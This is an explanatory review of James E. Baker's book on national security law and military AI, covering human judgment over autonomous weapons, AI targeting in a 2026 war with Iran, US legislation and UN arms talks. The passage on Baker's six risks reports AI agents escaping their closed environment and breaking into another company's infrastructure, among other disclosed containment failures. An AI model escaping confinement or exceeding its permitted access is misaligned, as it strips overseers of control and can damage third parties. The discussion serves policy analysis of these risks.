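# James E. Baker's "The Centaur's Dilemma": National Security Law and Military AI

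## The author, the book and the dilemma in its title

James E. Baker's *The Centaur's Dilemma: National Security Law for the Coming AI Revolution* is about how the United States should govern its use of artificial intelligence (AI) in war, intelligence and national security decisions. Brookings Institution Press released it on 1 December 2020. The centaur is a Defense Department metaphor for a human and a machine working as one unit, in which the machine adds speed and the human adds judgment. Baker uses the dilemma to describe the problem of gaining the security benefits of AI without losing control of the consequences. He writes as a lawyer, for readers who are not AI specialists, and gives roughly three quarters of the book to law, ethics and the way governments make decisions.

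### Baker's career and the 2018 warning

Baker served as a Marine Corps infantry officer, worked for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan and practised law at the State Department, according to the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology's profile *James E. Baker*. Two later posts bear more directly on the book. Between 1994 and 2000 he was deputy legal adviser and legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body in which the president and senior officials settle questions of defense and foreign policy. From 2000 to 2015 he sat on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, which hears appeals from courts-martial, and he finished there as chief judge. He then moved to Syracuse University, where he directs the Institute for Security Policy and Law. (He is not the James Baker who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and joined Anthropic in 2026.)

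Baker was writing about who should decide on the use of force long before he wrote about AI. Syracuse University College of Law's *Baker Publications 2025* (2025) lists a 2002 article on lawyers advising presidents during the Kosovo war and a 2003 article on targeting decisions and the commander in chief. Its earliest item on AI is a short report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security Law: A Dangerous Nonchalance*, dated 25 May 2018, near the end of a fellowship year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Baker had given a talk at MIT on 6 March that year, and the legal scholar Ebrahim Afsah says in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security* that it first got him interested in the subject. Afsah applies the word "nonchalance" to the decision-makers who have to manage the change AI brings, and adds that the difficulty of predicting that change is no excuse.

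Baker then published two book chapters in 2019, "Are We Ready" and "The Perfect Sentinel", and reused the second title for chapter 3 of the 2020 book. By then his general warning had become more specific. He writes in the book's introduction that AI was not yet a core national security subject, and that war colleges and think tanks had not absorbed it as they once absorbed nuclear doctrine. He also writes that the country had no ethical framework, legal framework or operational doctrine to match AI's benefits and risks. In spring 2020 he urged the government, in the *New York Times* and on Just Security, to use the Defense Production Act against Covid-19. This 1950 statute, which lets a president direct and fund private industry for national defense, is also the one that chapter 7 of the book gives the most weight.

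### A briefing for generalists

The book has two parts. In Part I, which shares the book's title, Baker explains what AI is (chapter 2), what soldiers and intelligence agencies can do with it (chapter 3) and what could go wrong (chapter 4). Part II, "The Centaur's Choice", is about regulation. It covers, in order, a legal framework and constitutional law, the statutes that apply to private industry, the lessons of arms control and the law of armed conflict, and tools outside law, such as professional ethics codes and corporate responsibility. The concluding chapter has the same title as Part II, which fits Baker's view that somebody has to choose.

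Baker wrote the book for policy officials and lawyers who will have to decide about AI without being experts in it. It contains what he would say "if I were asked to brief a senior official about AI", and he expects them to use the index to dip into it. He also warns them that when he describes how the government could use a law, he is not recommending that it should. Because the book works largely by analogy and by stretching old statutes, a reader could easily mistake his survey of available powers for a list of recommendations.

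Baker defines AI as "a process of machine optimization relying on algorithms, data, and calculation" which lets a computer do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. He also describes it as a constellation of technologies, not a single piece of hardware or software. That description comes from the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, as the Syracuse University Institute for Security Policy and Law's *National Security Law for the Coming AI Revolution* (2021) shows. Baker lists AI's strengths as classifying data, recognizing patterns and weighing probabilities. These are the strengths of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few. If AI is a constellation of technologies, lawyers cannot regulate it as they would a missile, because there is no single object to count, inspect or ban.

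Autonomous weapons, drone swarms and deepfakes attract the attention, but Baker thinks it would be a policy mistake to study them and neglect logistics and manpower. He expects AI's effects in those two areas to be profound and to come sooner.

### The American policy on human judgment

Baker starts from a statement he attributes to the secretary of defense in 2016. The department would keep a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" whenever it used lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but it might stop doing so if another country did first. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. A human in the loop approves each action, while a human on the loop watches and can override the machine. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation.

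Baker pairs this statement with the department's formal rule, which requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". He takes this to mean that, in theory, a person either decides to fire or can stop the weapon after it starts shooting, which is the centaur model.

The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued on 21 November 2012 to reduce the chance of what it called "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that its drafters had many causes of failure in mind, from human error and coding mistakes to lost communications and enemy hacking. But the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that appears nowhere in department policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains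 Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It does require a demanding review by senior officials before anyone develops such a weapon, with some exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper in which "appropriate" is "a flexible term", with no one level of judgment that suits every case. The binding rule was therefore always looser than the secretary's promise, and the policy does not make the centaur model a legal requirement.

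The rule still appears to stand in December 2026, though under pressure. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current version, keeps the wording on human judgment and adds that systems must be rigorously tested. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December no news report had announced a new text.

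A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how any revision would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Some senators want to prevent the Pentagon from revising the rule on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the phrase harder to remove but would not clarify what it means. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that people also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

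The condition in the 2016 statement, that another state might go first, may already have been met. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones flew at Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, outside their operators' control. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that the Russians had trained them to find fuel canisters, and that one miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all. He calls it the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons used against civilians. The attack does not automatically change American law, because the condition was part of a secretary's statement and is not in the rule on human judgment. But it removes a reason for restraint that American officials once gave in public.

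### How speed and control pull apart

Software can sense, calculate and predict faster than any person, so it can track targets or link data in ways that people cannot. Militaries buy it largely for this speed. The dilemma is how much of the system's work a person should review. If someone has to review each step, the system slows to that person's pace, and in Baker's words "you may lose some or all the advantage". Without any review, the system stays fast but can do harm before anyone notices a mistake.

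A hypothetical example, which is not Baker's, illustrates the problem. Suppose that 40 drones approach a ship and will all arrive within 60 seconds, and that one supervisor must deal with them. The supervisor has 1.5 seconds for each drone. If a proper check takes ten seconds, the supervisor can check only six, and the other 34 go unchecked. Checking all 40 would take 400 seconds of attention, or seven people working in parallel without a pause. An attack with 80 drones would double the checking time needed.

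If the supervisor is in the loop, the weapon waits for approval, so the 34 unchecked targets get through. If the supervisor is on the loop, the weapon fires at all 34 unless the supervisor stops it, and one of them might be a friendly aircraft. The supervisor has the same 1.5 seconds in both arrangements. At this tempo, being on the loop works much like having no human there at all, even though it looks like a compromise between control and speed. Baker's policy sources treat the two positions as equally acceptable.

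Two decisions follow for Baker. The first is when to rely on the machine alone and when to use it only to strengthen a human decision. A commander might well choose the machine against the incoming drones, since the danger is immediate and the targets carry no crew. Speed matters little for a strike on a building that somebody has watched for a week. The second decision is how to keep positive control of a technology that works at machine speed and sometimes cannot be explained. More time does not solve this second problem, because even with ten minutes a supervisor may still have no way to find out why the software labelled a fishing boat as a threat.

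Baker doubts that a cautious government could hold to a decision to accept being slower. He argues that evenly matched rivals each look for a marginal gain in speed, data or autonomy, and take shortcuts in time and safety to get it. The direction of American policy in 2026, at least, supports his argument. A Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can verify it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

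### The six risks

In Chapter 4, "Sitting on a Hot Frying Pan", Baker sets out six risks, beginning with the unintended consequences of using new or complex technology. Operators may trust a system too much or too little. In the accidents he has in mind, the technology failed or, "just as often", it worked as intended but people misunderstood or misapplied it. Afsah recounts a Cold War case that shows the value of a skeptical operator. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's automated warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov sensed a false alarm and disobeyed his orders, preventing a possible retaliatory strike. He had time to doubt the warning, which a process designed to run at machine speed would not allow.

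The second risk is that AI will unsettle relations between states while extending the power and reach of authoritarian governments. The third is the arms race, with the shortcuts already described. Baker's fourth is that AI will lower the cost of conflict and so make conflict more likely. The planners of the new American command see low cost as an advantage. Vincent quotes its mission as including "winning the cost exchange", and Hegseth has compared cheap drones to the longbows that beat armored French knights at Agincourt. Cheap weapons might tempt leaders into wars they would otherwise avoid, but they might equally deter an attacker, and the memo doesn't settle which is more likely.

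Fifth, Baker expects machine speed to worsen the existing faults of national security decision-making. This extends the dilemma from the gun crew to the president's advisers, who may find that the situation has changed before they meet. The sixth risk is the theoretical one from "unfriendly AI" and from superintelligence, a hypothetical era when machines become generally smarter than humans. Baker finds the philosophical questions interesting but says that more immediate and pragmatic risks will come first.

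That ranking looks too simple given the general-purpose agents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, counts this among the serious containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within weeks of one another. These systems were not superintelligent in Baker's sense. The case does not fit his first risk well either, because the problem was more that the agents escaped confinement than that an operator trusted a system too much or too little. Baker was right that serious trouble would arrive before superintelligence, but he grouped machines that act against their operators' wishes with the remote and theoretical dangers, and they appeared in the same summer as the drones at Zaporizhzhia.

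### Policy by default

A complaint about who sets AI policy underlies Baker's six risks. Most AI research takes place in companies and universities, and he cites a McKinsey estimate that corporations spent between $26 billion and $39 billion on AI in 2016. By comparison, the whole Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2007 dollars. Baker argues that because no lead agency forms national policy, the people who build and deploy AI set it through their separate choices, each with their own motives, much as industry did with social media. He calls the result "lowest common denominator decisionmaking". He warns that if officials don't make these choices deliberately, courts will make some of them piecemeal and the rest will be made in a crisis.

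Part of this is now out of date. Presidents have since issued national policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 addresses the power of private suppliers. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Implementation has lagged. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports on a study by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that works for Congress. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's own plan were incomplete in April. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities,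 including writing guidance for generative AI.

Baker did not expect legislators to keep up with the steady growth of computing power. "Moore's Law is always faster than statutory law and case law", he writes. He therefore prefers laws that require good process and checkpoints to laws that name a technology or dictate a result. Part II builds on that preference and sets out three purposes that national security law should serve, along with a "Turing test" of whether the government can make decisions in time.

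## Decision processes and the law that could govern military AI

Baker wants national security law to give officials authority to act and mark the "left and right boundaries" of that authority, set a process for making decisions, and express legal values, many of which he also regards as security values. He thinks a regime needs all three, so a law that grants a power without saying how officials must decide to use it is incomplete.

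The American covert action statute doesn't depend on any particular technology, so it would cover an influence campaign by AI agents as readily as one by radio. It lets the president order secret operations abroad, but the president must first sign a written finding that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective, and must report it to the congressional intelligence committees. If there is no time to write a finding, officials must make a record at once and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. The statute also forbids covert action meant to influence American politics or media.

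Baker prefers process because he expects AI to change in ways that legislators cannot foresee. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons supports his view because it covers only weapons, while much of the AI in the 2026 war with Iran helped people plan strikes. An analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says that new proposals would bring these planning tools under some form of governance too.

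Process rules have their own weakness, because officials can waive them. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board in January 2026 that can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. Baker does say that policy choices belong in law "where necessary". Some results may also be worth dictating. For example, a flat ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not need rewriting each time the models improve.

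### A Turing test for government

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Baker proposes "a different kind of Turing test" for the government's capacity to make decisions. The government's decision processes pass if they build partnerships with private companies, work from day to day, and move at machine speed when necessary and at human speed when that is wiser.

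Baker describes a shift from Daniel Webster's imminence to Turing's "instantaneousness". Webster, as secretary of state in 1841, argued that self-defense justifies a first strike only when the threat leaves "no moment for deliberation". Under that standard, a person still had to recognize the threat, but software might have to answer a cyberattack before anyone knows it has begun.

The test has no pass mark, so it works better as a list of aims than as a measurement. Judged by those aims, the Pentagon's record in 2026 is uneven. Its strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. The June presidential memorandum made assurance, the work of ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but did not name an office to do this work or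 direct money to it.

Baker draws on nuclear planning for decisions that cannot wait. Nuclear planners could not count on having time to consult during an attack, so they settled doctrine and chains of command beforehand. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. This is pre-delegation, which means deciding in advance what a subordinate or a machine may do without asking again. *Preparing National Security Officials for the Challenges of AI* (Bunnell, 2022) quotes Baker's conclusion that "pre-delegation to humans and to machines in the form of code is essential", even more so with AI than with nuclear weapons.

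Doctrine has to come first, because otherwise nobody knows which decisions to delegate to software. A navy might agree that a ship's software may fire on uncrewed objects within a set distance but never on anything that could carry a crew. Engineers would then have to turn "could carry a crew" into sensor readings and thresholds, and commanders and lawyers would have to check that the code matched what they had agreed.

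The nuclear comparison fails because AI may leave far less time for decisions. Bunnell, a former general counsel of the Homeland Security Department, notes that leaders may have a few minutes to assess a nuclear attack, while a contest between algorithms may leave nanoseconds. A president can ask a question or refuse within a few minutes, but nobody can do either in a nanosecond, so people must make all their judgments earlier, when they write and test the code. An officer with pre-delegated authority can also hold fire when something looks wrong, as Petrov distrusted his false alarm in 1983, but software may not hold fire in a case that its designers never considered.

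### Why adding a human may not help

Pre-delegation moves human judgment to an earlier stage, but many rules add a person to the decision itself. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add that person carelessly. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they see that machines handle repetition well and people handle context well, and assume that combining them will provide the strengths of both.

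Combining people and software can also create new faults. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's driving software switched itself off less than one second before a crash and handed control to the driver. People may cope better than software with strange debris in the road, but these drivers had too little time to prevent the crash and were likely to be blamed for it.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system and to say what the human is there to do. They take no side on whether humans or machines should decide. A human who is there to correct errors needs training, clear information and enough time. One who is there to add friction should slow the process down, but the military bought the system for its speed, and a law that merely requires "a human" doesn't resolve that conflict.

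Baker's emphasis on process answers part of this objection. A law governing process can require designers to test the person and the machine together, and can settle before deployment who decides and with what information. In *National Security Law and the Coming AI Revolution*, a report that followed the book, Baker (2021) also tells lawyers to move past "bromides" about humans in the loop and apply principles to particular systems. But a checkpoint also puts a person in the loop, so a law that requires an officer's signature without considering how much time the officer has would satisfy the preference for process and still be open to the objection.

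### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The question of time became practical when the American air campaign against Iran began at the end of February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that it was using AI tools to manage the data.

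The main system was Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the user chooses a weapon or aircraft, orders the strike and watches its effects. On this description, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person gives the order.

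The software did much of the work before the order. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize the first day's roughly 1,000 targets. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly even used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath that xAI's Grok had helped Maven send over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* say Maven helped plan and coordinate the campaign's 13,000 airstrikes over 38 days.

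The pace of the campaign gives reason to suspect hasty review but does not prove it, because public accounts do not give the time that people spent on each target. The totals work out to roughly one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of one strike every four minutes over the campaign. Just Security reports that the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven. But teams can work in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. If 50 teams had divided the first day's list, each target could have had 72 minutes of review.

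The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, but news organizations reported the destruction of civilian facilities and critics blamed overreliance on AI, according to the Arms Control Association. Early in the campaign, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has publicly established that an AI error caused it. By July, according to Just Security, reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. If that reporting is right, the process failed more than the software did, because a check existed and commanders overrode it.

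The campaign also complicates Baker's account of speed as something rivals force on each other. The United States and Israel chose when to begin. Striking fewer targets on the first day would have given Iran a chance to move or hide its weapons. But American planners had more time than a ship's crew under attack, and their own plan created some of the time pressure they faced.

### What Congress has proposed

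Several senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill draws on most of them, and the Arms Control Association says it largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The bill defines this as being able to supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the context in which the weapon operates. The rule would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons.

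Just Security describes a process in which the Pentagon would sort systems by how much human judgment each one needs, test them in realistic conditions, train operators to question their outputs, and record failures. The bill also bars AI from launching nuclear weapons, conducting certain domestic surveillance, or using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's original proposal let the defense secretary waive the limit on lethal force, but the Senate's version does not. The Senate's version also omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

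Most of this is the kind of law Baker favors, and its definition of responsibility describes the human's job more fully than the existing directive does. The bills still don't specify how much time or information an operator needs, and they don't limit the pace of operations. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft calls the undefined word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill a loophole that would probably make it meaningless.

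The House's version is less prescriptive, but it would make the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons directive to AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. Negotiators from both chambers must agree on a compromise, which usually reaches a vote in December or January.

### Constitutional questions at home

Where statutes are unclear, Baker expects the government and its opponents to fight over AI in court, with both sides relying on the Constitution. The First Amendment protects speech, which makes deepfakes hard to suppress. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that even lies about military medals can be constitutionally protected. If a foreign intelligence service released a fake video of an American general announcing a surrender, and thousands of Americans reposted it, the government would therefore need a stronger reason than the video's falsity to order a platform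 to delete their posts.

The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for a search warrant. In his review of the book, the Army lawyer Timothy Litka quotes Baker's prediction that AI results "will serve as a predicate for probable cause". If the police asked to search a man's home only because face recognition software had matched a blurred photograph to his driver's license, a careful judge would want to know how often the software errs with similar faces and images, which the police may not know.

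Under the Fifth Amendment, the government owes people due process before it takes away their liberty or property. If an agency bars a traveler from flying because an algorithm flagged him as a threat, what must it tell him when the data are secret and its own officials can't explain the result? Litka lists biased data among the book's concerns here, and the traveler would have no way to discover such a bias in order to contest it.

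A criminal defendant also has a Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses, and Baker asks whether this includes a right to "question the author of the algorithm". The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that prosecutors who rely on a forensic laboratory's report must generally make an analyst available for questioning. A large AI model has many authors, and perhaps none of them could explain why it produced a particular match.

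### Emergency powers and secret inventions

The government can also stretch older statutes to cover AI. Baker treats two others as central alongside the Defense Production Act.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over a serious foreign threat can block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. President Biden used the act in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The act is of little use for a purely domestic problem.

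The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if publication might harm national security. The government can renew the order each year, and the inventor can claim compensation. The act has limited reach over AI because a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets may never apply for a patent.

### Lessons from arms control and the law of war

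Baker examines what carries over to AI from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. Verification carries over poorly. Nuclear inspectors can measure enriched uranium, and chemical weapons inspectors can visit declared factories. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and one difficulty is that the same equipment can serve a vaccine program or a weapons program. This dual-use problem is worse for AI, because the same planning software can route ambulances or bombers and its owner can copy it in minutes.

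Baker concludes from the nuclear agreements that "the perfect should not be the enemy of the good enough". Bunnell explains that such agreements can reduce risk even when they are not binding or universal. For AI, this favors promises about how it is used, such as keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions, over limits on who may possess it. Such promises would also be hard to verify, but other countries could cite them as a standard.

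The law of armed conflict offers closer analogies. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Baker asks whether the doctrine could apply to security uses of AI generally. Applying it would give commanders a reason to learn what their software does. But it is hard to say what a commander "should have known" about an error that even the developers cannot explain, and a commander cannot punish software as they would a subordinate. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would reduce the uncertainty by making a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.

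Baker also considers extending the legal review that new weapons must pass. Litka asks whether the government has people who can do such reviews, and do them early, during research and development. Traditional review is also designed for a finished product. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, so one test before deployment is no longer enough. If the Pentagon replaces a model every few months, lawyers will have to repeat their reviews just as often.

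The landmine treaty is a different kind of precedent, about who writes the rules. A grassroots campaign led to the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The United States never joined. Gade, in *BOOK REVIEW*, reads Baker's account as a warning to American officials about diplomatic inaction when opinion at home and abroad no longer matches their position. The treaty also shows the limits of rules made without the major powers. Russia and China did not join either, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn out of fear of Russia.

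### The UN talks in late 2026

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons may soon have to decide whether to follow the landmine example. Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide later whether it will be legally binding.

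The wording weakened during the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that a 2 a.m. draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

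Those states could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that most states at informal talks in Geneva in June wanted a new UN process on military AI as a whole. China supported the idea, Russia insisted on consensus, and the United States did not attend.

The landmine ban is an unusually close precedent, because Canada launched the Ottawa process in October 1996, a few months after a review conference of this same convention had failed to agree on a ban. But many armies could give up mines without losing much, while the leading military powers see AI as a source of advantage. A treaty without those powers could still stigmatize autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them.

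## Ethics codes, research review boards and corporate responsibility

In chapter 10, Baker looks at what could guide AI until there are treaties and statutes, which depend on agreement that may never come. He grants that law is binding, democratic and national in scope, but it is hard to pass, and legislators often settle on the least that everyone will accept. He therefore examines professional ethics codes, the boards that review university research, and corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning the duties a company accepts beyond what the law requires.

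Baker returned to these three tools four months after the book came out, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. He adds that law can also go too far, because rigid rules may burden a field that needs flexibility. The paper gives the specific rules, objections and remedies.

### What professional codes leave open

The National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which Baker thinks is probably the most important for AI, uses similar words and asks members to "strive to comply with ethical design". He compares this wording to a UN resolution that "calls on" states to take "appropriate" action. Neither code specifies, for example, how many false alarms are too many in target-recognition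 software built for a navy.

The rules for lawyers have more force, because states adopt versions of the American Bar Association's model rules and license lawyers under them. Lawyers must be competent and diligent and take reasonable measures to protect clients' secrets. But the rules don't mention AI, and Baker wanted guidance on what "competent" means for a lawyer who advises on it. The association issued a formal opinion on generative AI in 2024, though the opinion deals mainly with lawyers' own use of the software.

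Baker has four objections to relying on ethics codes:

- Many codes do not bind anyone, and a voluntary promise competes badly with money or ambition. He suggests asking an engineering professor whether the IEEE code is a stronger incentive than being first to a patent.
- Most are too general to settle a hard choice. The Asilomar principles, which about 100 practitioners drafted at a California conference in 2017, ask developers to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards" but give no examples.
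- Codes that do bind a profession tend to reflect the lowest common denominator, "the basement of permitted conduct, not its ceiling". Concern about bias and privacy appears mostly in the voluntary ones.
- Each code gives the view of one profession, and often only of the members who joined the association and helped to write the rules.

The first and third problems are hard to fix together, because drafters may have to drop a code's strictest rules to win support for making it binding. They can include stricter rules in a voluntary code, but they can't enforce them.

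Baker wants ethics codes to include indicative actions, which are concrete examples of how to comply with a principle. If the principle is equality, an indicative action might require the training data for a facial recognition system to include a meaningful cross-section of people by gender and race. Without such examples, he argues, each developer will define terms such as "appropriate human control" to suit their own values.

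The example of balanced training data is much easier to check than a promise of equality, because an inspector can count the faces in a data set. A system trained on balanced data might still misidentify one group more often, perhaps because the cameras handle some skin tones badly, so a second indicative action could require developers to measure the error rate for each group. Somebody would have to keep these examples up to date, but Baker points out that professional bodies can amend a code faster than Congress can pass a law.

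Baker also sees a use for codes that nobody enforces. In 2018 a coalition of civil society groups issued twelve Universal Guidelines for AI, which include a right to know the basis of an AI decision and a right to have a person make the final decision. He suggests that legislators use the guidelines as a checklist, so that they leave something out only by choice. For example, a right to an explanation might be appropriate for a traveler whom an algorithm has kept off a flight, but not for the crew of an enemy warship.

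### Reviewing research before it starts

American universities already review some research in advance. A federal regulation known as the Common Rule requires institutional review boards (IRBs), which Baker calls internal review boards, to review federally funded research on human subjects. Researchers submit a plan, and the board weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and checks that participants will give informed consent. It can approve the plan, require changes or reject it.

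Much AI research has no human subjects. A laboratory that trains software to find trucks in satellite photographs experiments on nobody, so the Common Rule doesn't apply, even if an air force later uses the software to choose targets. Baker asks whether it is time for "a common rule for AI", which might require researchers to provide:

- a counterintelligence plan, to protect the work from foreign spies;
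- a plan for managing the data and protecting its integrity;
- proof of the algorithm's design before anyone deploys it;
- a plan to reduce bias;
- the limits of the research;
- a declaration of which people would be in, on or out of the loop.

The last item would make the truck laboratory think about human control long before anyone built a weapon around its software.

Baker asks universities and officials to consider a stricter test for high-risk projects, either by placing a burden of proof on them or by applying a precautionary principle. These projects include those that link AI to warning systems or to physical or cyber weapons, create counterintelligence risks, or remove people from active control. Researchers would have to show that a doubtful project was safe enough before it could go ahead, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

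Baker treats federal policy on dual-use biological research as a model for governing AI. The policy covers 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, and it makes funders, universities and lead researchers each responsible for part of the safeguards. But he criticizes an older federal framework for biotechnology, from 1986, because it covers only the items on its list. A list of risky AI techniques would probably go out of date even faster, which is another reason he prefers process to fixed results.

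Companies pose the larger difficulty because they do much of the most advanced AI research, often without federal funding. Baker suggests they might set up review boards too. A university board must have at least one member from outside the institution, but a company that created a board voluntarily could fill it with its own employees and overrule it when a product was late.

Early review also matters for lawyers, Baker's own profession. In chapter 10, in passages that Litka quotes, he argues that a lawyer who does not understand AI "will not be invited into the decision making room". Such lawyers will miss the research stage and arrive, if at all, when the system is in use, with "fewer opportunities to ask the right questions". This is plausible because many legal questions are also design questions. During research, a lawyer can ask for training images of ambulances and for a record of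 why the software flagged each target. Once the system is in the field, adding either might mean retraining and retesting it, and a commander who needs the system that week is unlikely to agree.

### What it means to be an American corporation

Baker thinks that where the law doesn't address an issue, corporate social responsibility may be the main influence on how a company behaves. Companies' motives vary. He writes that AT&T helped the government with electronic surveillance out of patriotism before a 1978 statute set up a system of court orders. In 2018, Google withdrew under employee pressure from Project Maven, which used AI to detect vehicles and other objects in video from American drones. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to leave.

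Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Palantir supplied it for the war with Iran. Google also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, but dropped the list in 2025. One company's refusal on ethical grounds can therefore change the military's supplier without changing its capabilities, and the company's later managers can reverse the decision.

Baker wants companies to set up a formal process for deciding their national security policies, and to ask, "What does it mean to be an American corporation?" He leaves the answer to them. One company might conclude that it should never sell surveillance tools to an authoritarian government, and another that it should also help the Pentagon when asked. He believes that directors have more discretion than observers think, although some people hold that their main duty is to shareholders. He favors a stakeholder model, in which consumers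 and employees have a say alongside shareholders and executives, and describes it as essentially a public-private partnership.

Baker expects four issues to shape relations between companies and the government: "uniformity in response", business with and in China and Russia, encryption, and privacy. He does not explain the first, which presumably means whether companies will all respond to government requests in the same way. Encryption had already caused a public fight over whether a court could make Apple help the government get data from an iPhone. The list omits suppliers' restrictions on how the armed forces may use their products, which became a central dispute in 2026 when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use.

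The government can also push companies to act responsibly without passing a detailed AI law. Baker mentions contract terms, tax credits, and official certificates for good practice that insurers could consider when setting rates. But contract terms can work against restraint too, as the Pentagon's 2026 strategy shows.

### The Pentagon's five principles since January 2026

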